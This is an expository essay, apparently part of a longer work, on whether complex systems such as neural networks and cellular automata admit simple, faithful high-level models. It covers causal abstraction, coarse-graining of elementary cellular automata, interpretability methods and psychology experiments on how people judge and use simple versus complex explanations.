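Few tables of inputs and outputs have a short description. There are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible tables of yes-or-no outputs for sixteen yes-or-no inputs, but fewer than $2^{65{,}516}$ descriptions with under 65,516 bits. So fewer than one table in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the table itself. Most of these tables look like a series of coin flips, and nobody would train a network to reproduce one. But a network that recognises objects has to store a great deal about what chairs, dogs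 and bridges look like, and there may be no short way to state it.

### Understanding the recipe

In 2019, Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording noted that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They concluded that the network is far easier to understand through the code that makes it than through its connections or the responses of its units. They conjectured that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists should therefore concentrate on learning and development. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly note that people specify how an AI network learns, but not what it learns.

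But the 100 lines don't describe the trained network, because the same code produces different weights if it learns from X-rays instead of street scenes. To reproduce a particular network, we would also need the training images, their order and the random starting weights. A million images of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, while ten million weights of four bytes each take up 40 megabytes, so this full description would be about 2,500 times as long as the list of weights it produces. It would also be deep in Bennett's sense, since computing the weights from it means repeating the training.

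A person who knows the recipe can answer some what-if questions without running anything. For example, they can say that a network trained without pictures of zebras would probably not label zebras correctly, but they can't say what would happen if someone switched off a particular unit. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the full training history. It treats what it would mean to understand these networks as an open question.

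### Explaining a system by its constraints

Cao and Yamins (2021) defend this kind of understanding more fully in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. In their view, a system is intelligible when we understand how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it. Those factors include its parts, the task that evolution or training shaped it to perform, and the limits under which it developed. With this kind of explanation, we can understand why a system has its form even if nobody can briefly describe how it works.

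One of their examples is V1, the first area of the visual cortex. Many neurons there respond to edges at particular angles, and a one-line formula called a Gabor filter describes their responses fairly well. Someone who knows the formula can picture how a neuron's response changes as a bar rotates. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field instead trained a one-layer network to transmit its input accurately while keeping its total activity low, and it developed similar edge detectors on its own. The trained network has no neat formula, but its training goal suggests why a visual system would detect edges.

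Deeper networks extend the argument to later areas of the visual cortex. Researchers trained them to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, then used linear maps to compare their layers with recordings from primate brains. Although the networks had not been trained on neural data, they predicted the neurons' responses at least as well as models fitted directly to such data. Untrained networks did worse, as did layers matched to the wrong brain area and idealised models that were given the correct category. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be an extraordinary coincidence if the task and the architecture did not force networks and brains towards similar solutions. They concede that although the deep network predicts V1 more accurately than the Gabor formula, it is much harder to think with.

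They use the name *contravariance principle* for the general idea that the harder the task, the smaller the set of systems that can perform it. They define task $A$ as harder than task $B$ if every solution to $A$ also solves $B$, which makes the principle true by definition. It does not follow that the remaining solutions are more alike, because a small set can consist mainly of extreme cases.

The three-gate circuit is a good case, in which constraints reveal a lot. One gate reads inputs 1 and 2, another reads inputs 3 and 4, and a third combines their results. Each gate can have any of 16 truth tables, so there are 4,096 circuits of this shape. If inputs 3 and 4 are always 0, 128 of these circuits solve the "same relation" task, and their second gate can have any table. If all four inputs vary, only 4 circuits solve it. In each of them, the first two gates compare their inputs, and the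 circuits differ only in whether 1 stands for "same" or "different" at each of those gates.

A person who knew only the task and the circuit's shape could therefore work out what every gate does. This depends heavily on knowing the shape. If the circuit may pair its inputs in any way, there are 12 solutions, including the wrong circuit that compares input 1 with 3 and 2 with 4.

Cao and Yamins recommend starting with a realistic, difficult task, or else using a network only just large enough for an easier one. Experimenters often start with the simplest version of a task instead, but an easy task allows many unrelated solutions, so we may learn little about the brain from a model that performs it.

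They also list cases where the approach fails. Evolution may have found one solution by accident when several others would have worked, or an animal's development may have blocked the alternatives. The task doesn't explain a feature that arose this way, and an artificial network trained on the task might not share it.

A constraint-based explanation helps a person understand the process that made the network. Its variables are the task, the architecture and the learning rule, and the trained network is their effect. A person who grasps it can say how the network would have differed if someone had trained it on another task, which meets the ability test for that process. To predict the effect of changing an internal value, they still need a model of the network itself. They can derive this model from the constraints only when the constraints rule out nearly every alternative, as they do for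 the four circuits.

### A microprocessor that resisted neuroscience

Failing to find a simple model is weak evidence that none exists, so people might turn to the recipe too early. In 2017, Kording and Eric Jonas applied the standard causal and statistical tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor. They could observe every part of the chip, and it certainly had a high-level description, because engineers had designed it in modules and levels. But the tools didn't recover meaningful high-level properties, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues recount in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026).

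The thirteen-variable network shows how such a failure can happen. Neuroscientists often disable one part of a system at a time and record what goes wrong. If we hold each hidden unit at 0 in turn and run all sixteen inputs, we get these results.

| Unit held at 0 | Wrong answers | Inputs that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $H_1$ | 4 | Those that begin 1, 0 |
| $H_2$ | 4 | Those that begin 0, 1 |
| $H_3$ | 4 | Those that end 1, 0 |
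| $H_4$ | 4 | Those that end 0, 1 |
| $K_1$ | 4 | First pair differs, second matches |
| $K_2$ | 4 | First pair matches, second differs |
| $K_3$ or $K_4$ | 0 | None |

Every row is correct, but a researcher might conclude that $H_1$ detects inputs that begin 1, 0. The circuit's first gate doesn't appear in the table, because $H_1$ and $H_2$ together compare inputs 1 and 2. To find the gate, someone has to guess that the network makes this comparison and then change both units at once. A chip with thousands of parts has far too many combinations to try without a good guess.

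Checking a guess seems to be easier. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues assembled ten simulated systems whose high-level explanations are undisputed, and made broken versions of each by altering either the system or the explanation. They tried more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Only measures based on interventions reliably separated the good explanations from the broken ones, and only when the interventions also covered parts of the system that the explanation left out. The measure they propose, the *causal abstraction error*, passed every test and could give a stable result with as few as 30 interventions.

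Their extra requirement is stricter than the definition of constructive abstraction. The map from the network to the circuit ignores the $K$ units, but holding $K_1$ at 1 on the input 1, 1, 0, 0 changes the answer from "yes" to "no". So the map would fail the test unless we grouped the $K$ units with the output.

The benchmark contains only systems with known explanations, so we can't use it to find out how many systems lack one. Finding out requires systems small enough to search exhaustively.

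### Cellular automata and irreducibility

Rule 110, the eight-bit rule that may have no general shortcut, is one of 256 *elementary* cellular automata. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so a rule specifies eight outputs, which gives $2^8$ rules. Stephen Wolfram sorted them into four classes. Class 1 rules settle into a steady state, class 2 rules produce repeating or nested patterns, class 3 rules produce patterns that look random, and class 4 rules produce structures that move and interact in complicated ways.

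Wolfram hypothesised that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method can predict their state after $t$ steps with drastically less work than running all $t$ steps. He also suggested that irreducible systems are common in nature and that this is why scientists find complex systems hard to model.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that this assumes we want to predict every detail. They divided the row into blocks of $N$ cells and looked for a rule $P$ that turns each block into a single coarse cell. If $A^N$ stands for $N$ steps of the original rule and $B$ for one step of the coarse rule, the condition is

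$$P\big(A^N(x)\big)=B\big(P(x)\big)\quad\text{for every row } x.$$

This has the same form as the condition for causal abstraction. It holds for every possible row, so it also holds when someone resets cells by hand before a coarse step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the variants produced by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. Twelve of these belong to class 3, but rule 154 and its variants belong to class 2, whose behaviour is easy to predict. The researchers didn't know whether the failures reflected something deep or just a lack of computing power.

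The count of 240 means little unless we know what the coarse versions leave out. The table gives some examples from their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. A black cell is 1 and a white cell is 0.

| Original rule and block size | Coarse version | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 (class 2), blocks of 2 | Rule 150 | Whether the two cells match | Which cells are black |
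| 146 (class 3), blocks of 3 | Rule 128 | Whether a block is entirely black | Every other pattern within a block |
| 184 (a model of traffic), blocks of 2 | A three-state rule | The number of cars in a block | Where in the block a single car is |
| 110 (class 4), blocks of 6 | A 63-state rule | Almost everything | The difference between two of the 64 possible blocks |
| 110 (class 4), blocks of 5 | Rule 0 | Whether a block reads 01010 | Everything else |

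The change from rule 146 to rule 128 turns a random-looking system into one of the simplest kind. Under rule 146, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Checking the cases shows that three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row. A block of three cells is therefore entirely black only if, three steps earlier, it and the blocks on either side were entirely black, which is rule 128 applied to blocks instead of cells.

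The coarse rule is exact, but it soon provides little information. If the starting row is random, the chance that a given block is entirely black is 1 in 512 after one coarse step and 1 in 32,768 after two. The rule correctly predicts the way large black areas shrink. Elsewhere it predicts only that a block will contain some white, while the original rule continues to produce an intricate pattern.

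Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two ways that coarse-graining can lose information, and only the second can make a complex rule simple. The 63-state version of rule 110 merges two blocks whose differences would have vanished anyway, so it loses nothing of lasting importance. The move from rule 146 to rule 128 merges blocks whose futures can differ more and more widely, but those differences never appear in the coarse cells.

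A coarse version can also be larger than the original. Rule 110 has a table of eight rows, while its 63-state version needs $63^3=250{,}047$ rows. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 states (28 per cent) by merging, but a table for the remaining 2,965 would have 26 billion rows. These versions cover more steps at a time, but they are no easier to hold in mind.

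The move from rule 110 to rule 0 has the opposite problem. No row can produce the sequence 01010 under rule 110, so the coarse version correctly predicts that the sequence will never appear after the first row. Israeli and Goldenfeld describe this kind of predictability as trivial. They found a more interesting case in a 14-state automaton that can imitate any other. One of its coarse versions has four states and never changes. It records three kinds of lasting structure in the original and ignores more complicated details.

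Later searches have found more coarse versions. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched for cases in which one elementary rule is a coarse version of another. With blocks of seven cells, there are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each possible block, but their program could discard most of them early. It found 56 new pairs of rules with blocks of five or six cells, and none with blocks of seven. They leave open how to prove that a search has found every pair.

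An irreducible system can still have a simple and exact high-level model, but irreducibility limits what that model can predict. No simple model can answer every question about rule 110, but some can answer particular questions, though not necessarily ones a person cares about. The worry about incomprehensible systems is therefore more precisely that a system may have no simple and faithful abstraction *that answers what we want to know*.

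### How much depends on the way a system is built

Some kinds of system are much more likely than others to have a coarse version. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks of two, giving each block four possible states, and could reduce about a third of the elementary rules to a coarse rule with two states. When they tried the same with random four-state rules, they succeeded about once in 16 million attempts. Reduction works far more often for the blocks because a short rule generates their behaviour, which gives it a lot of hidden regularity.

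They tested this explanation by generating random rules with varying amounts of structure. As the rules became more compressible, the proportion with a coarse version approached 100 per cent. The trend was similar when they required the map to send half the states to 0 and half to 1, which excludes trivial cases like the move to rule 0. They conjecture that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse version at a large enough scale, and offer numerical evidence but no proof.

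Structure can matter more than size in neural networks too. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* includes an example with 5,000 neurons whose connections confine the activity to six dimensions. Suppose, leaving out random noise, that the neurons' activities $x$ change according to $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, and that the 25 million weights in $W$ can be factored as $W=UV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ have six columns each. If $z=V^{\top}x$, then

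$$z_{t+1}=(V^{\top}U)\,z_t .$$

The six numbers in $z$ determine the next state of all 5,000 neurons, and a table of 36 numbers describes how $z$ changes. If $W$ could not be factored in this way with fewer than 5,000 columns, no list of fewer than 5,000 weighted sums would determine the next state. So two networks of the same size can differ greatly in how much they can be simplified.

This suggests building networks to be easier to understand. In a *weight-sparse* network, most connections have a weight of zero. If each layer has 1,000 units and every unit takes input from the whole layer before it, tracing one unit's value back through three layers involves 2,001,000 connections. If each unit takes input from only four others, the same tracing involves at most 84. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers with sparse weights, aiming for smaller circuits. Barez and colleagues list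 the approach among methods for making networks interpretable by design.

A small circuit doesn't guarantee that people will understand the whole network. A sparse network that recognises a thousand kinds of object has to store what each kind looks like, so it may need more units, and each circuit may cover only one narrow task. But spare capacity also seems to make networks harder to understand, as it did for the tiny networks trained on logic gates.

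Sparse training doesn't help with a dense network that already exists. Anthropic's *attribution graphs*, also from 2025, are an attempt to explain such networks. Researchers build a substitute for parts of the trained network out of sparser, more interpretable features, then trace which features contributed to a particular answer. The graph describes the substitute, so it explains the original only to the extent that the two respond alike to interventions. If a dense network has no simple abstraction for some task, the substitute will either be as complicated as the network or give different answers.

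## Do people understand simpler explanations better? The experiments

If a system has no short and faithful model, the people who work with it must use either a long model or an inaccurate one, so it matters how much a model's length hinders them. The case for short models depends on claims about what people can remember and follow. Researchers can test these claims, but their experiments measure three different things: which explanation people prefer, how well they think they understand, and how well they can predict or control the system afterwards. Only the last measures understanding in the sense of being able to answer what-if questions, and most of the studies measure one of the other two.

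### How well people think they understand a zipper

In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of everyday devices. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Then they rated their understanding again.

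The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later researchers found the same illusion in experts and children.

One explanation is that people confuse two levels of description. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they may mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone connecting a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, a person who knows that pulling the tab up closes a zipper has a faithful high-level model and can answer what-if questions about the tab, but may wrongly think they can also answer questions about the teeth.

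Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, argues that people have only skeletal frameworks of how the world works, which they fill in as needed, partly by relying on experts. People's causal models are therefore normally coarse, and people misjudge how much their models cover. Short explanations could make this misjudgment worse. *The Flatland Fallacy* proposes that simplistic explanations lead people to believe they understand more complex phenomena, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be vulnerable to the same illusion. Even if people rate a short model higher than a long one, we still don't know which one lets them predict more.

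### The price of a second cause

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, measured how much probability people will give up for an explanation with fewer causes. Students imagined they were doctors on the planet Zorg, where an alien had two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. When Lombrozo asked for the "most satisfying" explanation without saying how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease.

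That may just be good reasoning, since having two diseases is usually less likely than having one. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, 268 had one of the other two diseases, and 280 had the other. If those two diseases occur independently, about $268\times280/750=100$ aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is twice as probable. In a third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading the numbers.

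| Odds of one disease against two | Chance that one disease is right | Chose one disease after reading numbers | Chose one disease after seeing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 47% | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 39% | 41% |

The students did respond to the probabilities, but the simpler explanation had a head start. Lombrozo estimated that the group who read the numbers chose roughly as if

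$$\frac{\text{share choosing one disease}}{\text{share choosing two}}\approx 4\times\frac{\text{probability of one disease}}{\text{probability of two}}.$$

At odds of 1 to 2, this gives a ratio of 2 to 1, which matches the 67 per cent in the table. The factor of 4 is uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from 2.3 to 6), and it was closer to 2 for the students who saw cases.

Most of this preference disappeared when Lombrozo did the multiplication for the students. In a fourth experiment, she told one group that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, compared with 50 who had the single one. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent of students who had to work out the number themselves at the same odds. She asked another group for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one, without giving them the extra number, and 46 per cent still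 chose the single disease. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* also reports that simplicity had little or no effect on probability estimates when the researchers stated the joint probability.

The students seem to have used the number of causes in place of a probability they didn't have. Poor arithmetic can't fully explain their choices, because 69 per cent of those in the second experiment correctly solved a separate problem of the same kind. These students were hardly more likely than the others to choose two diseases. If people value simplicity mainly as a clue to what is true, they have less reason to care about it when choosing between models already known to be faithful.

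### Counting only the causes left unexplained

In Lombrozo's scenario, the explanation with fewer causes also has fewer *unexplained* causes. Pacer and Lombrozo separated the two counts in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. In one of their scenarios, an alien has symptoms that appear only when two diseases, Tritchet's and Morad's, are present together. The alien may have caught them separately, or a third disease, Hummel's, may have caused both. The explanation with Hummel's disease has three causes, but only Hummel's is unexplained. The explanation without it has two causes, both unexplained.

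Of the people who read this scenario, 83 per cent chose the explanation with three causes. Others read about a simple chain, in which Tritchet's disease causes the symptoms by itself and Hummel's is one possible cause of Tritchet's. Both explanations then leave one cause unexplained, and 44 per cent of people chose the longer one, not significantly different from half. This experiment had only 36 participants, but a second with 291 gave the same pattern. In the second, Pacer and Lombrozo also showed people 120 aliens so that they could see how often the diseases occurred together. In the chain scenario, people's choices followed these frequencies. In the other scenario, they chose the explanation with one unexplained cause more often than the frequencies justified, as if they had started out about 69 per cent confident in it.

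When people talked about simplicity, they used a different standard, the total number of causes. Only 25 participants in the second experiment mentioned simplicity when asked to justify their choice, and 22 of them were defending the explanation with fewer causes in total.

Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people like a single root cause because it is useful for predicting and changing its effects. They tested this by varying how reliably Hummel's disease led to the other two. It did so in 18 of 19 aliens in one version and in 18 of 39 in another, while the evidence always favoured separate diseases by 2 to 1. The more reliable the link, the more often people chose the explanation that started with Hummel's. Even when the link was weakest, 53 per cent chose it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from the frequencies.

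Roughly half of the people recruited for each experiment failed the comprehension checks, so these numbers come from unusually careful readers. The results still count against measuring simplicity by the number of variables, as far as people's preferences go. But counting unexplained causes doesn't help us choose among the three faithful models of the four-input network, because the network, the circuit and the table all have the same four unexplained causes, their inputs.

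### A favourite explanation can distort memory

Lombrozo also asked the students who had seen cases to estimate how common each disease was. The single disease actually affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When the odds were 1 to 2 against it, students who had chosen it estimated 19 per cent on average, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated 8 per cent. At odds of 1 to 10, the estimates were 29 and 10 per cent, though this difference wasn't statistically significant by itself. Students who chose the single disease were no worse at estimating how common the other two diseases were.

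Pacer and Lombrozo tested whether misremembering the cases led people to choose an explanation or resulted from choosing it. They asked 168 people to estimate the number of cases and choose an explanation, varying which task came first. They then measured how far each person's memory exaggerated the number of cases that fitted the explanation with one root cause, relative to the number that fitted the alternative. When the evidence was evenly balanced, people who favoured the single root cause exaggerated by about 14 cases more than those who didn't if they gave their estimates first, and by about 41 more if they explained first. Committing to the explanation therefore seems to have added to the distortion.

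These are among the few experiments that compared the beliefs people formed with the facts, and a preference for simplicity made those beliefs less accurate. But they tested memory for past cases, not the ability to predict the effects of an intervention.

### When people prefer more causes

*Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reviews several studies in which people preferred the more complex explanation. In one, Zemla and colleagues took three answers to each of eight questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The questions covered history, public health, law and social policy, and 235 people each rated one answer.

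Answers that people rated as more complex also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.49 across the 24 answers. Quality also correlated with the number of root causes (0.64) and the number of words (0.60). Word count no longer predicted quality once the researchers controlled for how articulate people found each answer, so longer answers may have done well partly because better writers wrote them. How well the parts of an answer fitted together predicted quality better than any measure of complexity, with a correlation of 0.82.

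Correlations among 24 answers can't show that extra causes improve an explanation, because the longer answers may have been better in other ways. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes a controlled follow-up by Zemla and colleagues. They gave people explanations containing one of two causal mechanisms or both, and people preferred the explanations with both.

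This seems to contradict the experiments on Zorg, where people favoured fewer root causes, possibly because a single disease in Lombrozo's scenario was always enough to produce both symptoms, whereas few single causes are enough to produce a war or a change in the law. That is probably only part of the reason, because when Hummel's disease led to the other two less reliably, people chose it less often, but still more often than the frequencies justified. Blom and colleagues report Zemla's own suggestion that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* supports this. Its participants preferred to cite several factors that together are sufficient for an effect, instead of only the factor that differs between a case where the effect occurs and one where it doesn't.

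Causal structure also changes people's preference for simple explanations. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one in one of three causal structures. They strongly favoured one cause over two when there were two independent effects, and modestly favoured it when there was one effect and the two causes were jointly sufficient for it. In the third structure, they preferred the complex explanation.

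Samuel Johnson and colleagues, whose work Blom and colleagues also review, offer a theory that fits both kinds of result. They propose that people treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely before seeing any evidence, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. Which sign matters more depends on the case. People in their studies favoured simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones.

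People may also want an explanation to be as complicated as the event. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer described events with either one relevant detail or three. According to a summary by Blom and colleagues, people found more complex explanations more satisfying in both cases, but extra complexity raised satisfaction more for the events with three details.

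### Exact details and coarse claims

On one view, the best level of description contains only what makes a difference. "The slope was steep" should then explain a landslide better than "the slope was 37 degrees", provided that any steep slope would have given way. Bechlivanidis and colleagues tested whether people agree. They gave 61 people a made-up newspaper report about a landslide and three explanations to rate. The first used exact figures, the second replaced them with terms such as "steep", and the third kept the figures and added irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the soil.

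People gave the explanation without figures the lowest rating. They rated the other two about equally, although they recognised that the irrelevant facts had barely contributed to the landslide. They also judged a "steep slope" to be at least as much a cause as a slope of 37 degrees. A second group of 61 people gave the same pattern of ratings for explanations of a poor strawberry harvest.

The researchers then used 12 shorter stories and changed one detail at a time. In one, a driver has an accident after either "eight vodka shots and three glasses of gin and tonic" or "an excessive amount of alcohol". The exact versions scored 77 on average and the general ones 67. This time, adding an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the bar, lowered the average score from 76 to 70. Blom and colleagues add that people no longer favoured exact terms when those terms didn't convey how the cause worked.

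The preference for exact details makes it harder to defend proportionality as a description of which explanations people like. It doesn't show that proportionality is a bad standard for explanations, since people may take precision as a sign that the speaker is well informed.

In other situations, people seem content with coarse claims. Kinney and Lombrozo point out in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that we say "smoking causes lung cancer" without giving the number of cigarettes or their tar content, although both affect the risk. They call this *lossy compression*, because the short claim omits information about what the effect depends on. The omitted information has no practical value for someone who has already decided to avoid cancer by not smoking at all.

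When they wrote this, Kinney and Lombrozo knew of no experiment that directly tested whether people compress general causal claims in this way. They list indirect evidence, including experiments in which people ignored alternative causes when estimating the probability of an effect. In another experiment, people who had to explain why items belonged to a category relied more than others did on a single feature that fitted most cases, instead of an awkward combination that fitted all of them.

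*Building compressed causal models of the world* (2024) directly tested when people prefer compressed causal models, in six studies with 2,364 participants. People preferred the more compressed model when compression lost no information. When it did lose information, they accepted the loss only if the information didn't matter for the decisions they expected to make.

This agrees with other evidence that people judge explanations by what they need them for. *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) reports three experiments in which people rated an explanation more highly when it supported the inferences their current task required. *Stability, breadth and guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) also cites evidence that people prefer a causal claim that holds throughout a population to one that is equally strong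 on average but fails in some groups. Simplicity is therefore one of several things people look for in an explanation, and they readily give it up for a more useful one.

### What happens when people have to use the explanation

Computer scientists have tested performance more directly, because they want to know whether people can work with the output of machine-learning systems. Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people sets of logical rules about what fictional aliens like to eat or which medicine they need. Participants used the rules to work out the system's answer, check an answer the researchers suggested, and answer a what-if question about whether a change to the inputs would make a correct answer wrong.

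Lage and colleagues made the rules more complex by lengthening them, by defining new concepts that other rules then used, or by repeating the same terms in more of the rules. Complexity mainly slowed people down and made them less satisfied, with no consistent effect on how many mistakes they made. New concepts slowed people down more than repeated terms did. This pattern held in both the food and medicine settings and across the three tasks.

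New concepts slowed participants down, which matters for causal abstraction because a high-level model often shortens a description by introducing new variables. Users have to learn each variable before the model saves them any work. Participants might also have made more errors if they had been more rushed, so the experiment doesn't show that complexity is harmless to accuracy.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the main task, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. The versions made practically the same predictions, so any difference in performance had to come from how the researchers presented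 the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. This is the clearest evidence here that simplicity improves the ability to answer what-if questions, and the model had to be both small and visible. But these people didn't follow the model's advice more closely when doing so would have improved their estimates.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, as it was about an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since people studying the weights may have paid less attention to how odd the apartment was. People who can predict a model's output can therefore still miss its mistakes.

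| What researchers varied | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One cause or two (Lombrozo) | Preference | One preferred, unless people knew the joint probability |
| One mechanism or two (Zemla and colleagues) | Preference | Two preferred |
| Exact or general terms (Bechlivanidis and colleagues) | Preference | Exact terms preferred |
| Length, new concepts and repetition (Lage and colleagues) | Performance | People slower, most of all with new concepts, but errors not consistently higher |
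| Two visible features or eight (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Performance | Two easier to simulate, but advice followed no more closely |

The performance studies modestly support the view that people can use simpler models more easily. They can't show what makes a good abstraction, because the aliens' rules and the apartment model were the systems themselves, with no lower level. Participants never had to rely on a coarse model of something more detailed.

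### The missing experiment

As of 2026, no published experiment appears to have given people different high-level models of the same known low-level system and then tested what they could predict about it. Blom and colleagues came fairly close. They started with a program that draws conclusions such as "this ship is fishing illegally" and records every step of its reasoning. They removed steps according to three rules to produce explanations at several levels of detail, and showed these to 123 members of the public and five industry experts.

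People generally preferred the more detailed versions, but wanted at least the lowest-level logical steps removed. They valued information that tied the causes together more than facts they regarded as common sense. Experts didn't need the background knowledge that some other readers did. But Blom and colleagues measured satisfaction, so we don't know which version would have helped people predict the program's next conclusion.

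The four-input network would be a good system for the missing experiment, since anyone can compute the right answer to every question about it. Researchers could randomly assign people to learn one of four models:

- the circuit of three "same or different" gates
- the same circuit built from fifteen gates of a single kind, with the results of the two comparisons labelled
- the wrong circuit, which compares input 1 with 3 and input 2 with 4
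- the rule that the answer is "yes" when the number of 1s is even

Everyone would first rate how much they liked the model and how well they understood the network. They would then answer two kinds of question without a computer, under a time limit. One kind would ask for the network's answer to a given input. The other would ask what happens if an experimenter copies the result of the first comparison from one run into another. The table shows the average score expected from someone who used the model perfectly and guessed wherever it gave no answer.

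| Model | Questions about inputs | Questions about copied values |
|---|---|---|
| Three gates | 100% | 100% |
| Fifteen gates | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong circuit | 100% | 50% |
| Even-number rule | 100% | 50% |

Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of length, because their models give the same answers to every question on the test. If the people with fifteen gates were slower but just as accurate when they had enough time, a longer model would take more effort to use without reducing what people could work out. If they made more mistakes even with enough time, the case for short models would be much stronger. The other two groups would test whether a short model creates a false sense of understanding. People in these groups might rate their understanding as highly as the people with the right circuit do, but they couldn't do better than chance on the copied values.

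The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 63 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two groups. If half the recruits failed the comprehension checks, as in the experiments by Pacer and Lombrozo, the researchers would need to recruit about 500 people. They could then repeat the test with the sixteen-input tree, whose fifteen "same or different" gates are harder to keep in mind unless people notice the pattern.

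## When is a simpler but less accurate model the better one?

The circuit in that proposed experiment is exact on all sixteen inputs, but most high-level models people use are only roughly right. Beckers and Halpern expect the mappings between levels to be approximate in most real-life settings. They also point out that people sometimes have an accurate causal model that is too complicated for them to understand. Someone in that position may have to give up some accuracy to get a model they can follow, and they need a way to judge how much they are giving up.

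### Measuring how wrong an abstraction is

A high-level model is exact if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. If the results differ, we can measure the distance between them. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, take the largest such distance as the model's error. If $u$ stands for circumstances outside the model and $d$ for the distance between two high-level states, then

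$$\text{worst-case error}=\max_{i,\,u}\ d\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i,u)),\ \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)},u)\big).$$

An error of 0 means the abstraction is exact. The definition leaves the choice of $d$ open, because researchers care about different variables. Someone who doesn't mind wrong predictions about a person's height can give height a weight of zero.

Their main example is a model of El Niño that Eberhardt and others had earlier derived from wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid across the Pacific. It has one variable for wind and one for sea temperature, and one state of the temperature variable matches what climate scientists call El Niño. Its predictions are informative but only approximate.

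In a probabilistic version, Beckers and colleagues average the error over all circumstances, weighted by how likely they are, instead of using the error in the worst circumstances. Another version uses the probability that the error reaches a serious level. These measures can rank the same two models differently.

Suppose a thermostat brings a room to exactly the temperature on its dial, except on the one day in fifty when someone leaves the window open and the room ends up 10 degrees colder. A short model leaves out the window and predicts that the room always reaches the temperature on the dial. A longer model includes the window, but its maker used a thermometer that reads one degree low, so every prediction is one degree too low.

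| Model | Worst-case error | Average error | Chance of an error of at least 3 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial only | 10 degrees | 0.2 degrees | 2% |
| Dial and window | 1 degree | 1 degree | 0% |

The short model is better on average but worse in the worst case. A tenant who only wants to be comfortable should use it, but one whose seedlings would die on a single cold day has reason to prefer the longer model.

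This version of the measure averages the error over circumstances but still uses the worst intervention. Suppose the 10-degree error came from one faulty position among the dial's fifty, instead of from the window. Turning the dial there would always produce the error, so the short model's score would go back up to 10, however rarely anyone used that position.

Beckers and colleagues also weight each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention by how likely it is. For example, a heater with a fan will hardly ever bring a room to 70°F by overheating one corner and freezing the rest. With this weighting, a model is not penalized for failing in cases that nobody would bring about.

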